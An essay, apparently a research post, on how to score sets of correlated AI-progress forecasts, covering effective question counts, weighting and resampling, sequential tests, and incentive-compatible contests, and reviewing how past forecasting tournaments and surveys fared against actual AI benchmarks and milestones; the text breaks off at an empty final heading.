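In the first experiments, Lee and colleagues switched a civilisation's government to a republic or gave the civilisation 500 extra gold. They compared each model's original forecast with the one it made after being told of the change, and scored both against the changed game. The average score improved for all nine models, by 0.029 to 0.057 for the new government and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

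Claude Opus 4.5 did less well in a separate test. Its Brier score was 0.169 on the original questions and 0.165 when the question contained an "if" with no real change behind it, so conditional wording alone did no harm. With the real change of government, the score rose to 0.360, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. The changed game may have been harder to predict, but the model clearly didn't forecast the consequences well.

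Lee and colleagues call these experiments demonstrations, and the game is a limited substitute for AI development because its rules are fixed and its players follow simple programs. Even on ordinary questions, the nine models' average Brier scores ranged from 0.220 to 0.313, so some did worse than if they had answered 50% every time. Skill in the game is still somewhat related to skill elsewhere, since models' results in the game and on real events had a rank correlation of 0.43.

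Editing a saved game shows what could happen on the other branch, but one run of each branch can't separate the effect of the change from luck. Lee and colleagues propose running the same position many times with different random numbers and comparing the forecast with how often the event occurs. In the three-milestone example, a few dozen runs would show the error in the optimist's forecast for B without A. Researchers could also test directly whether forecasters who do well on the branch that happens do equally well on the others, which no record of real AI forecasts can show.

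## How much evidence a set of correlated questions holds

A forecaster who answers twelve questions about next year's AI development may have made only one judgement, about how fast AI will progress. Anyone who treats the results as twelve separate tests will be much too confident about which forecaster is better.

Metaculus gives the example of its questions on whether each of 15 countries would confirm infections with a strain of mpox before 2025. If the virus spread, many countries would report cases, and otherwise few would. If the outcomes always matched, the 15 questions would hold no more information than one. In practice countries differ somewhat, so the set holds more information than one question but less than 15 independent ones.

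### The effective number of questions

Suppose two forecasters answer the same $n$ questions, and subtract one forecaster's score from the other's on each. The average of these differences, $\bar d$, is the evidence about who is better. If each difference has variance $s^2$ and the average correlation between two of them is $r$, then

$$\text{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{s^2}{n}\left(1 + (n-1)r\right).$$

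With independent questions the variance would be $s^2/n$. The correlated set is therefore worth as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

independent questions, which is its effective number of questions. Survey statisticians call the denominator the design effect, and they need it when they interview several people from the same household.

| Average correlation $r$ | 12 questions | 50 questions | Upper limit |
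|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 50 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.7 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

At a correlation of 0.5, twelve questions hold about as much evidence as 1.8 independent questions, and adding more questions cannot raise this above 2. Even a correlation of 0.1 limits the set to the equivalent of ten independent questions.

The correlation in the formula is between score differences, so it depends on which two forecasters we compare. In a twelve-milestone version of the three-milestone example, each milestone is still 90% likely in a fast world and 10% likely in a slow one, and an honest forecaster gives each 0.5. If a rival gives all twelve 0.9, the differences between their Brier scores have a correlation of 0.64, and the set is worth 1.5 independent questions. If a rival instead gives six milestones 0.9 and the other six 0.1, a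 fast world improves the rival's scores on the first six and worsens them on the rest, so these effects largely cancel. The average correlation is then −0.06, and the set is worth 33 independent questions.

The formula also assumes that every question counts equally and has the same variance. If two forecasters nearly agree on ten of the twelve questions, the other two supply almost all the evidence. Counting every question equally can even make a larger set worse than a smaller one. If an organiser starts with four independent questions and adds eight near-copies of one of them, the twelve together hold only as much evidence as 1.7 independent questions, because one lucky guess now decides three quarters of the total.

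The formula is also limited because it describes only the variance. In the twelve-milestone example, the rival who always forecasts 0.9 beats the honest forecaster by about 0.16 per question in a fast world and loses by about 0.48 in a slow one. The rival's true average is a loss of 0.16 per question, but results near that are rare. A confidence interval based on the normal distribution therefore makes little sense here, even with the right effective number.

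### Why one history does not reveal the correlation

Each question resolves only once, so we can't calculate from the outcomes how two questions vary together. The spread of the score differences within one history is also misleading, because it leaves out the part that all the questions share. The expected variance within a history is $s^2(1-r)$, so the results look more consistent when the questions are more closely related.

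An ordinary t-test divides the average difference by its estimated standard error. Suppose eleven of the twelve milestones occur. The rival who said 0.9 every time is ahead by an average of 0.173 per question, with an estimated standard error of 0.067. The ratio is 2.6, which exceeds the 2.2 needed for significance at the 5% level. The analyst would conclude that the rival is the better forecaster, although the rival's expected score is much worse.

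In a fast world, eleven or more of the milestones occur 66% of the time, so the overall chance of this mistake is 33%. The test is supposed to limit it to 2.5%.

An analyst can use a joint forecast to estimate the correlation without observing other histories. The analyst simulates thousands of outcomes from the forecast, scores both forecasters on each, and measures how much the average difference between their scores varies. The result depends on whose joint forecast is used, so it makes sense to repeat the calculation with each forecaster's own. A comparison isn't decisive if it only appears so when the questions are assumed to be independent.

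### Weights for related questions

Metaculus developed a method for comparing AI bots with professional forecasters in its 2024 tournaments. An unrelated question gets a weight of 1. If the organisers repeat a question, the second version gets 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on. In a group of $N$ logically related questions, such as whether a quantity will exceed each of several thresholds, every question gets

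$$\frac{\log_2(N+1)}{N+1}.$$

Three related questions get a weight of 0.5 each, or 1.5 in total. A group of 64 questions, each asking whether a different team will win a basketball championship, gets a total weight of about 6. For questions that are merely similar, the organisers use their judgement.

The weights affect both the score and the confidence in it. Metaculus takes a weighted average of the score differences and divides their weighted standard deviation by the square root of the total weight. It then applies a t-test as if the total weight were the number of questions.

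If the twelve milestones formed one group, their total weight would be 3.4. If eleven occur, this weighting lowers the test statistic from 2.6 to about 1.4 and raises the value needed for significance to above 3, so the rival's lead is no longer significant. But if all twelve occur, which has a probability of 14%, the score difference is the same for every milestone, so the estimated standard error is zero and the test fails under any weighting.

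A total weight of 3.4 is also generous. The formula gives the same total as an average correlation of 0.5 for three questions, 0.23 for twelve and about 0.16 for 64. These correlations may suit many question groups, but a common driver doesn't get weaker when an organiser asks about more of its effects. An organiser who expects a correlation of 0.5 throughout could give each of the twelve questions a weight of $1/6.5 = 0.15$, for a total of 1.8.

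Weights can change rankings considerably. One bot in the 2024 tournament rose from 13th to 6th, in part because three bad forecasts about geomagnetic storms together counted as 1.5 questions. Metaculus acknowledges that reasonable people can disagree about weights and that its method doesn't capture all the correlations between questions.

### Resampling whole groups

Bootstrapping estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the observed results. Metaculus draws individual questions, with probabilities proportional to their weights. It expected this to give wider intervals than the t-test, but the intervals were narrower, so it made the t-test its standard method. For one bot, the interval for the average score was −8 to 20 with bootstrapping and −14 to 28 with the t-test.

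Drawing questions one at a time breaks up the groups and treats their members as separate pieces of luck. Resampling whole groups avoids this:

1. Before any question resolves, sort the questions into groups that probably share a cause.
2. After they resolve, add up the score differences in each group.
3. Draw as many groups as there are in the set, allowing repeats, and add up their totals.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and record how often each forecaster comes out ahead.

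In a hypothetical set of twelve questions, divided into four groups of three, one forecaster wins every question in three groups and loses every question in the fourth, always by the same margin. If an analyst resamples single questions, this forecaster fails to come out ahead in 5% of the samples. If the analyst resamples whole groups, the figure is 26%, which is fairer because the forecaster has in effect won three contests out of four.

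Four groups are still too few for a reliable interval. Metaculus warns that bootstrapping breaks down with fewer than about ten observations, and here each group is one observation. The method also assumes that the groups are independent. If the general pace of AI progress affects them all, the intervals are still too narrow. If the organiser puts all the questions into one group, every bootstrap sample is identical.

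### Fixing the analysis and spreading the questions

Choosing groups and weights involves judgement, so the organiser should fix them in advance along with the score. Metaculus recommends committing to the whole analysis before collecting data. For a correlated set, the commitment should also cover the scoring date and the forecasters to be compared.

The last item matters because, among many forecasters, some are likely to get impressive results by luck. If someone tosses 100 fair coins five times each, about three will land heads every time. Metaculus therefore chose a team of bots using questions that only bots answered, and compared that team with the professionals on a different set. It still kept the two sets apart in spring 2026, when the professionals and the bots shared 99 questions.

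This separation works less well when the same factor affects both sets of questions. A bot that forecast fast progress would do well on both the selection and comparison questions in a season when progress was fast. To avoid this, an organiser could choose the team in one season and test it in a later one.

Choosing questions that depend on different causes raises the effective number. Twelve questions with an average correlation of 0.5 carry as much evidence as about 1.8 independent questions. If they instead form four groups of three, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group and none between groups, they are equivalent to 6. AI questions will usually still have some correlation between groups, and if it is 0.2, the twelve are equivalent to about 3.2.

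The same arithmetic applies to asking three questions in each of four years. Questions about successive years are also correlated, but probably less closely than questions about the same year. Organisers have to wait longer for the results, but they can get part of the benefit sooner by looking for questions on which the forecasters disagree in different directions. If one forecaster expects higher benchmark scores and the other expects more revenue, a year of fast progress doesn't automatically favour either of them.

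### Comparing forecasters as outcomes arrive

People who follow a forecasting contest will want to check the results before it ends. With ordinary significance tests, each extra check raises the risk of mistaking a lucky streak for skill. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated two equally good forecasters over 600 outcomes. An analyst who tested at the 5% level after 150, 300, 450 and 600 outcomes, and stopped at the first significant result, wrongly declared a winner 12% of the time.

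Their alternative is to bet against the claim that one forecaster is at least as good as the other. Let $p$ be the forecast that the claim favours, $q$ the competing forecast and $S$ a proper score for which lower is better. A bettor who starts with one unit of money has, after one outcome,

$$E(y) = 1 + \lambda\,\frac{S(p,y) - S(q,y)}{\left|S(p,y_p) - S(q,y_p)\right|},$$

where $y_p$ is the outcome that favours $p$ and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the money at stake. If the outcome favours $p$, the bettor loses the stake. Otherwise the bettor wins an amount that makes the bet fair when the two forecasts have equal expected scores. If the claim is true, the bet doesn't make money on average.

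For example, let $p$ be 0.5, $q$ be 0.9 and $S$ the Brier score. The two forecasts have equal expected scores if the true probability is 0.7, halfway between them. A bettor who believes the forecast of 0.9 does best in the long run by staking two thirds of their money. Their total then grows by a factor of $0.9/0.7 = 1.29$ if the event occurs and shrinks to a third if it doesn't.

The bettor reinvests everything on each new outcome, so the factors multiply. If the claim is true, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 5%. The analyst can therefore check after every outcome and stop as soon as the money reaches that level. But such a test has less power than an ordinary test with a fixed end date, so it usually needs more outcomes.

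Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, object that Henzi and Ziegel's claim is too strong, because it requires one forecaster to be at least as good as the other at every step. The claim is false even if the other forecaster is much worse from Monday to Saturday and only slightly better on Sundays, so rejecting it is little evidence of who is better overall. Choe and Ramdas instead test the average difference and calculate a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with a probability of, say, 95%, all contain the true average difference at the time.

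Across 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019, betting odds had a better Brier score than FiveThirtyEight's forecasts, with an interval for the advantage of 0.0006 to 0.0027 per game. The advantage became clear only after about 10,000 games. With twelve outcomes, the simplest version of the interval extends at least 2.4 in each direction, so it covers every possible difference, because two Brier scores can never differ by more than 1.

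Neither method assumes that outcomes are independent. Both require forecasts made before each outcome, and Choe and Ramdas's main results also require a score with fixed limits. The Brier score has such limits, and the logarithmic score has them only if the organiser restricts how close to 0 or 1 a forecast may go.

The methods don't need independence because they judge each forecast against what was known when the forecaster made it. Suppose all twelve correlated milestones occur one after another, and the forecasters could revise before each. The bet against 0.5 grows to about $1.29^{12}$ (20.4 with the unrounded factor), and the analyst rejects the claim that 0.5 was at least as good as 0.9 throughout. The rejection is correct because after several successes the world was almost certainly fast and 0.5 had become a poor forecast, but it doesn't show that 0.5 was a poor forecast at the start.

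If both forecasters answer all twelve questions at the start, the bets can no longer be multiplied together. For forecasts made several steps ahead, Henzi and Ziegel multiply only bets that are at least that many steps apart, then average the products. Here no two bets are far enough apart, so the result is an average of twelve single bets, which can't exceed 1.29. Choe and Ramdas also describe forecasts made far ahead as a remaining challenge for their method. Most AI surveys collect such forecasts.

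Joint forecasts recover the lost evidence if forecasters commit to them at the start. A bet can pay the likelihood ratio, which is the common-driver forecaster's probability for the whole pattern divided by the independence forecaster's. If the independence forecast is correct, the expected payment is 1, so the limit of 20 applies as before. When all twelve milestones occur, the two probabilities are 0.141 and 1 in 4,096, so the bet pays 578. With a set of three milestones that all occur, it pays only 2.9, consistent with the earlier finding that a test on such a small set would take about 21 histories. Even a payment of 578 is evidence only against the independence forecast and doesn't prove that the common-driver forecast is right.

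### Prizes for the winner alone

Choe and Ramdas leave aside how forecasters respond to being compared. Forecasters maximise their expected score under a proper scoring rule by reporting honestly, but many contests reward only the top scorer. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, describe two forecasters who believe an event has probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't occur, and that forecaster puts the chance of this at 20%. By reporting more than 0.9, the first forecaster would win if the event occurs, and so would expect an 80% chance of winning. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games said that he had modelled his competitors' likely entries and optimised his own to win a prize.

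Correlation makes the strategy that Paleka and colleagues warn about more effective. In the three-milestone example, the rival who reports 0.9 every time is using this strategy. The rival has a worse expected Brier total than a forecaster who honestly reports 0.5, but wins whenever all three milestones occur. The common driver makes that outcome about three times as likely as it would be under independence.

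Asking more questions protects against such bets only if the questions are independent.

| Chance of winning on the total Brier score | 3 milestones | 12 milestones |
|---|---|---|
| Rival at 0.9 beats honest 0.5, common driver | 36.5% | 48.7% |
| Rival at 0.9 beats honest 0.5, independent milestones | 12.5% | 7.3% |
| Honest 0.5 beats two rivals, at 0.9 and at 0.1, common driver | 27% | 2.6% |
| Honest 0.5 beats the same two rivals, independent milestones | 75% | 85% |

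On twelve correlated milestones, an honest forecaster almost never wins against two rivals, one forecasting higher and the other lower. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example, in which every event has the same unknown probability, either 1/4 or 3/4. The ideal advance forecast is 1/2 for each event, but someone who guessed the right probability will look better.

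Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly the best policy if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner. Their solution, called ELF, is a lottery. The organiser picks one question at random and, among $n$ forecasters, gives forecaster $i$ a winning probability of

$$\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{n}\left(\bar B_{-i} - B_i\right),$$

where $B_i$ is the forecaster's Brier score on that question and $\bar B_{-i}$ is the average of the others' scores. The probabilities add up to 1. Forecasters can't affect the others' scores, so they maximise their chance of winning by minimising their own expected Brier score, which means being honest. Correlation between questions makes no difference, because the lottery uses only one of them.

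Against the two extreme rivals, the honest forecaster wins ELF 38.7% of the time, whether there are three milestones or twelve. That is far better than 2.6%, but not much better than the one-third chance each entrant would have if all three were equally likely to win. In an ELF contest with $n$ entrants, nobody can have more than a $2/n$ chance of winning, so even a perfect forecaster would lose at least 98% of the time against 99 others.

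ELF can also reward joint forecasts, because it works for questions with several possible outcomes, and the eight patterns in the three-milestone example can be the outcomes of one question. If ELF used half the Brier score over the eight patterns, the common-driver forecaster would beat the independence forecaster 54% of the time. The advantage is small, but the two would have equal chances in a contest that scored only the marginals.

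A second version, I-ELF, runs a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the questions are independent, the chance that the best forecaster wins approaches 100% as the number of questions grows. If the questions share a common driver, the rival who always reports 0.9 would win most of the lotteries in a fast world, so adding questions would move the honest forecaster's chance of beating that rival towards 50%. Witkowski and colleagues show that no mechanism can reliably find the best forecaster under every kind of dependence, because a thousand copies of one question still provide only one outcome.

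Frongillo and others proposed a more efficient lottery in 2021, based on an algorithm called Multiplicative Weights. It makes each forecaster's chance of winning proportional to

$$e^{-\eta \sum_t B_{it}},$$

where the sum is the forecaster's total Brier score and $\eta$ is a small positive number. A large $\eta$ would give the prize almost certainly to the leader and bring back the incentive to exaggerate. A small one keeps the best report close to the honest one, but the organiser then needs many questions before the better forecasters stand out. For independent events, the number required grows only with the logarithm of the number of forecasters, whereas the guarantee for I-ELF requires a number that grows slightly faster than the number of forecasters itself.

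The published version of the correlated-events paper, Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues (2025), gives the first guarantees of accuracy and approximate honesty for correlated events. The guarantees require a condition called block correlation. Each event may depend strongly on a block of at most $b$ events, including itself, but learning the outcomes of all the events outside the block must change the event's probability by less than a small amount $c$. Local elections are the standard example, because a race may be closely linked to others in the same state, while races in other states provide only a little information about it.

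The 2023 version gives exact figures. It measures accuracy as 1 minus the average squared distance between a forecaster's probabilities and the true marginal ones. With $n$ forecasters, the winner's accuracy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best with a probability of at least $1-\delta$ if $c$ is no more than $\varepsilon/20$ and the number of events is at least

$$\frac{400\, b^2 \ln(8n/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

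For ten forecasters, a tolerance of 0.1 and a probability of 90%, this is about 267,000 events with one event per block, and 2.4 million with three. These are worst-case guarantees, so far fewer events may be enough in practice. But the matching value of $\eta$ is so small that in a contest with twelve questions, every forecaster would have a nearly equal chance of winning.

A larger problem for AI forecasts is that the condition fails when all the milestones share a pace of progress. In the twelve-milestone example, the other outcomes can move a milestone's probability from 0.5 to almost 0.9. With blocks of one event, $c$ is therefore about 0.4, and $\varepsilon$ would have to be 8, although accuracy only runs from 0 to 1. Larger blocks don't help until they contain nearly every milestone. The result is useful for question sets with many small, weakly linked clusters, which is another reason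 to spread questions over different causes. For a set that depends mainly on the general pace of AI, it is safer to pay every forecaster according to a proper score than to award a single prize.

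## What the scored AI question sets show

Several organisations have compared sets of AI forecasts with what happened, mostly one question at a time. Most found that AI advanced faster than forecasters expected. How this reflects on the forecasters depends on whether they made many separate mistakes or one mistake that affected many answers.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, which organised it.

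Three of them were about the AI benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (general knowledge) and QuALITY (understanding long texts). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to the outcomes AI reached. The logarithmic scores in the table follow from those probabilities.

| Benchmark | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Superforecasters' score | Experts' score |
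|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.38 | 1.54 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 2.63 | 1.39 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 1.60 | 0.83 |
| Total | | | 6.61 | 3.76 |

The totals differ by 2.85, which is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio of about 17 to 1 in favour of the experts. Multiplying each group's three probabilities gives the same ratio, 0.0233 to 0.00135, because both calculations treat the benchmarks as independent.

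The three outcomes are unlikely to be independent, since a better language model tends to do better on all three. If both groups instead thought the outcomes were as dependent as possible, the least likely one would occur only when the other two did, so the probability of all three would equal the lowest of the individual probabilities. That is 21.4% for the experts and 7.2% for the superforecasters, which gives odds of only 3 to 1.

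The two groups may also have disagreed about how dependent the outcomes were. If the superforecasters thought the outcomes were as dependent as possible and the experts thought they were independent, the odds would be 3 to 1 in favour of the superforecasters. If those views were swapped, the odds would be about 160 to 1 in favour of the experts. The marginals alone therefore don't determine which group made the better joint forecast.

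This is only an illustration, because the figures are group medians. Perhaps nobody in either group held that exact set of probabilities, and a real comparison would need each person's joint forecast.

A fourth question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Adding this question raises the odds from 17:1 to 65:1 under independence, but only from 3.0:1 to 3.7:1 under maximum dependence. One reason to leave it out is that it can resolve early only if AI succeeds, which favours forecasters who expected an early date.

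Despite their lead on AI, the experts did not win overall. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the difference was not statistically significant. Experts and superforecasters were both too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The median expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50.

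Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about rare events or slowly changing quantities, so the result doesn't show that extending trends would have worked for AI. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median did not clearly beat the trend algorithm.

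Short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks, so the AI results are little help in deciding whose estimate of extinction risk to trust.

### The 2025 survey

The AI Digest survey drew a very different group. Epoch AI reports that most of the 421 respondents came through posts on X and a newsletter. Of the 73% who said they had professional or academic experience in AI, four in five had at most five years. Half the respondents expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. This was probably the group least likely to underestimate AI.

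| Question | Level when asked | Median forecast for 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
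| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The first six rows measure AI progress, and the outcome exceeded the median forecast in five of them. Even if the six were independent, unbiased forecasts would have five or more outcomes above the median 11% of the time. In two of the five, the outcome was barely above the median. Respondents underestimated Cybench scores, OSWorld scores and revenue, but they overestimated SWE-Bench Verified scores, and that overestimate is hard to explain by a general failure to take AI seriously.

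The survey also contains a better test of whether respondents were too cautious. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts than the rest. They scored slightly worse, though not significantly so, when they should have scored better if the whole crowd had been too cautious.

Part of the revenue miss came from an outdated starting figure, not from the pace of AI. The survey gave respondents a figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, the combined figure was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which would give about $22 billion from the correct figure. Measured in ratios, the outdated figure accounts for nearly half of the miss. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue grew about 4.8 times in the year and many respondents had extrapolated growth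 of two to three times.

Everyone who relied on the survey's starting figure would have made the same error. Shared errors can therefore come from the questionnaire as well as from events in the world, and asking more people does not remove them.

### The expert panel and Todd's review

The LEAP panel is broader. *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of its first results, lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between these professions were statistically significant at the 5% level, not many more than chance would produce. The professions are therefore likely to share errors too.

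Some of the panel's questions have resolved, and AI has already exceeded the panel's forecasts on others. The table combines the panel's published figures with those in Todd's October 2026 review.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Experts 75%, public 50%, for 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | Experts 14% for 2026, 33% for 2030 | At least 33% within weeks of the survey |
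| Length of software task completed 80% of the time | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Share of work assisted by AI | Most said about 4% for the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters $90 billion for the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

FrontierMath is the clearest case. According to Murphy and colleagues, only 23% of experts had a median forecast of 90% or more for 2030, and AI passed that level about four years early. However, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, so a September score may not be comparable with a forecast about the original set. The update can't explain the whole miss, because the best score had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, above the 32% Todd had forecast for a year later.

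The coding result looks more dramatic in percentages than in problem counts. The set had only 15 hard problems, so the median forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, and the new model solved five. According to a note to the Forecasting Research Institute's results, earlier models had each solved only one problem, but three different problems between them. The new model therefore added two to the number that AI could solve, which is a real improvement but small enough that luck could explain some of it.

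Forecasters may have overestimated how fast AI use at work would grow, even though they predicted too low a level. The panel's survey gave respondents a baseline that generative AI assisted 2% of US work hours in November 2024. The study behind that figure later raised its estimate, and Murphy and colleagues now use 4.1%. If Todd's 5.7% comes from the same series, the share rose by about 40%, while forecasters expected it to double.

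Todd compared individual forecasts with outcomes but did not calculate a proper score. Of his own formal forecasts, three had come out within his stated range or seemed likely to, and two had predicted much too slow a pace of progress. In his ranking, company leaders were slightly too optimistic, AI experts expected progress to be slower than it was, and superforecasters and the public expected it to be slower still.

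The timing of his review favours that conclusion, because forecasts for 2030 could already have proved too low by then, but not too high. The panel's median expert expected self-driving vehicles to provide 7.3% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027, up from 0.27% in late 2024. That forecast may prove too high, but nobody could count it as a miss in October 2026.

### The Millennium Prize problems

Almost nobody foresaw how soon AI would solve the most famous open problems in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in which the median forecast for AI solving such a problem was about 2054. In September 2026, AI solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models solved another, the Riemann hypothesis,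 on November 20.

Even so, the forecasters who gave the lowest probability for 2027 will get the best scores on LEAP's question for that year. The question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, accepts the solution. Because of the institute's two-year wait, neither 2026 proof can count before late 2028. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland says he gave 2027 only 2% because of this rule.

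| Forecast | 2027, will resolve no | 2030, if yes | 2030, if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert: 10% and 20% | 0.010 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Mayland: 2% and 40% | 0.0004 | 0.36 | 0.16 |

The scores in the table are Brier scores. The 2030 question could still resolve either way. The Poincaré conjecture is the one Millennium Prize problem solved earlier, and more than seven years passed between publication of its proof and the institute's decision. A similar delay would push acceptance of the 2026 proofs past 2030.

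Todd calls his own forecast, a 7% chance by December 2027, "woefully off", and it did badly misjudge what AI could do. Under LEAP's rules, it will still earn a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.005. That score would mislead anyone who used it to measure foresight about AI, because a forecaster could earn it by reading the prize rules.

A forecast from the summer of 2026 avoids this complication. Alexander reports that top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. AI did solve one, so the forecast's logarithmic score is 3.0, about the same as the total for four coin tosses forecast at 50% each. This is one of the most telling misses in the record because much of the year's progress was already visible when the forecast was made.

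### A lasting bias or one surprise

Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field where methods that work elsewhere seem to fail, and says that top forecasters have underestimated it every year. Some of the experts he consulted don't think there is a problem.

The record may reflect a lasting bias among forecasters, perhaps because they treat dramatic outcomes as implausible or misread how progress accumulates. Or they may have had a reasonable view of the pace of progress, but progress was faster than they expected, so their forecasts on every question that depended on it were wrong together.

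Suppose an analyst measures errors on a common scale, positive when AI does more than forecast. The error on question $q$ in question set $t$ then has three parts:

$$e_{qt} = b + u_t + v_{qt}.$$

Here $b$ is the lasting bias, $u_t$ is the surprise about pace that all questions in the set share, and $v_{qt}$ is specific to the question. Averaging over many questions in one set removes most of $v_{qt}$ but leaves $b + u_t$. Even a hundred questions about one year can't separate $b$ from $u_t$, and the same limit caps the effective number of questions. Only later sets can separate them, because the bias persists while forecasters learn from the surprise.

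| | Lasting bias | One surprise about pace |
|---|---|---|
| Later sets, after forecasters have seen the results | AI again does more than forecast | Misses in both directions |
| AI questions that depend little on capabilities | Also too low, if people underrate everything about AI | No consistent direction |
| Areas unrelated to AI | Too low if the cause is general caution about technology; otherwise no prediction | No consistent direction |

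### Later question sets

The tournament and LEAP misses and the 5% forecast cover three periods: mid-2022 to mid-2025, late 2025, and spring to autumn 2026. Forecasters in the later periods had seen the earlier results. If they were unbiased and had learned what they could, they would be about equally likely to overestimate or underestimate in each period, and the probability of three underestimates in a row would be 12.5%. A bias that made an underestimate 80% likely each time would raise that probability to 51%.

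The sequence therefore favours such a bias by about 4 to 1, regardless of how many questions each set contained. This evidence is modest, and it is weaker still because people noticed the pattern before anyone specified a test. But it counts against the idea that forecasters were surprised once, in 2022, and then adjusted.

An older set of forecasts is evidence against a long-standing bias. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, checked 32 milestones for which AI researchers had given dates. Their forecasts implied that about nine would be feasible by the time of the check, and Levermore judged that ten were. The forecasts' Brier score was 0.19. Making every forecast later or earlier by a factor of 1.5 worsened the score to 0.26 or 0.27. Progress was faster than expected in writing and coding but slower in games and robotics. Asterisk's *Through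 a Glass Darkly* counts only one result outside the experts' 90% ranges: AI had not yet beaten humans at the video game Angry Birds.

This record is less impressive than it looks. Someone who knew only that ten of the 32 milestones would happen, and gave each a probability of 31%, would have scored 0.21. Even if the milestones were independent, the number reached would have a standard deviation of about 2.2, so the closeness of the expected nine to the actual ten doesn't rule out a moderate bias. If the milestones share a common driver, it rules out even less. But the survey does make it hard to argue that experts have underestimated AI by a large and constant factor since 2016.

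FrontierMath provides a sharper test because two crowds forecast it. The AI Digest respondents expected a score of 40% by the end of 2025 and were almost exactly right. Todd joined LEAP in August 2025, when more evidence was available, and his forecast of 32% for the end of 2026 was still higher than most. The AI Digest respondents had foreseen the pace of progress with less evidence and expertise, so LEAP's miss looks more like a mistake in method than bad luck. But this is only one benchmark, and the AI Digest respondents missed Cybench by 20 points.

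### Misses in other areas

The clearest underestimates are in mathematics, coding, cybersecurity and task length, which all depend directly on what models can do. A shared surprise about capabilities would produce errors in all four areas. Forecasts on other AI questions were not consistently too low. The AI Digest respondents overestimated public concern about AI by a factor of three, and Todd's forecasts on GDP, employment and revenue don't look too low. His median for the leading companies' combined revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion.

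The tournament's forecasters were too optimistic about two climate technologies, which rules out a simple form of the bias explanation, in which forecasters are too cautious about all new technology. Hydrogen cost more than they expected, and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. These two misses may share a cause, such as slow investment in green technology, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence either.

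They also can't distinguish a surprise about AI from a bias specific to AI, since neither implies anything about hydrogen. Individual forecasts could help more. If the people most cautious about AI were also the most accurate on climate, that would suggest a general attitude to technology that led to accurate forecasts on climate but not on AI. The comparison of the two groups is slight evidence of this, but the experts on AI and on climate were mostly different people.

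By contrast, *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) describes some forecasters who did well on AI capabilities by taking trend lines seriously, even when the results sounded like science fiction, but did much worse on politics and culture. This suggests that success on capabilities, like failure, may come from a single assumption about pace.

### Whether forecasters are learning

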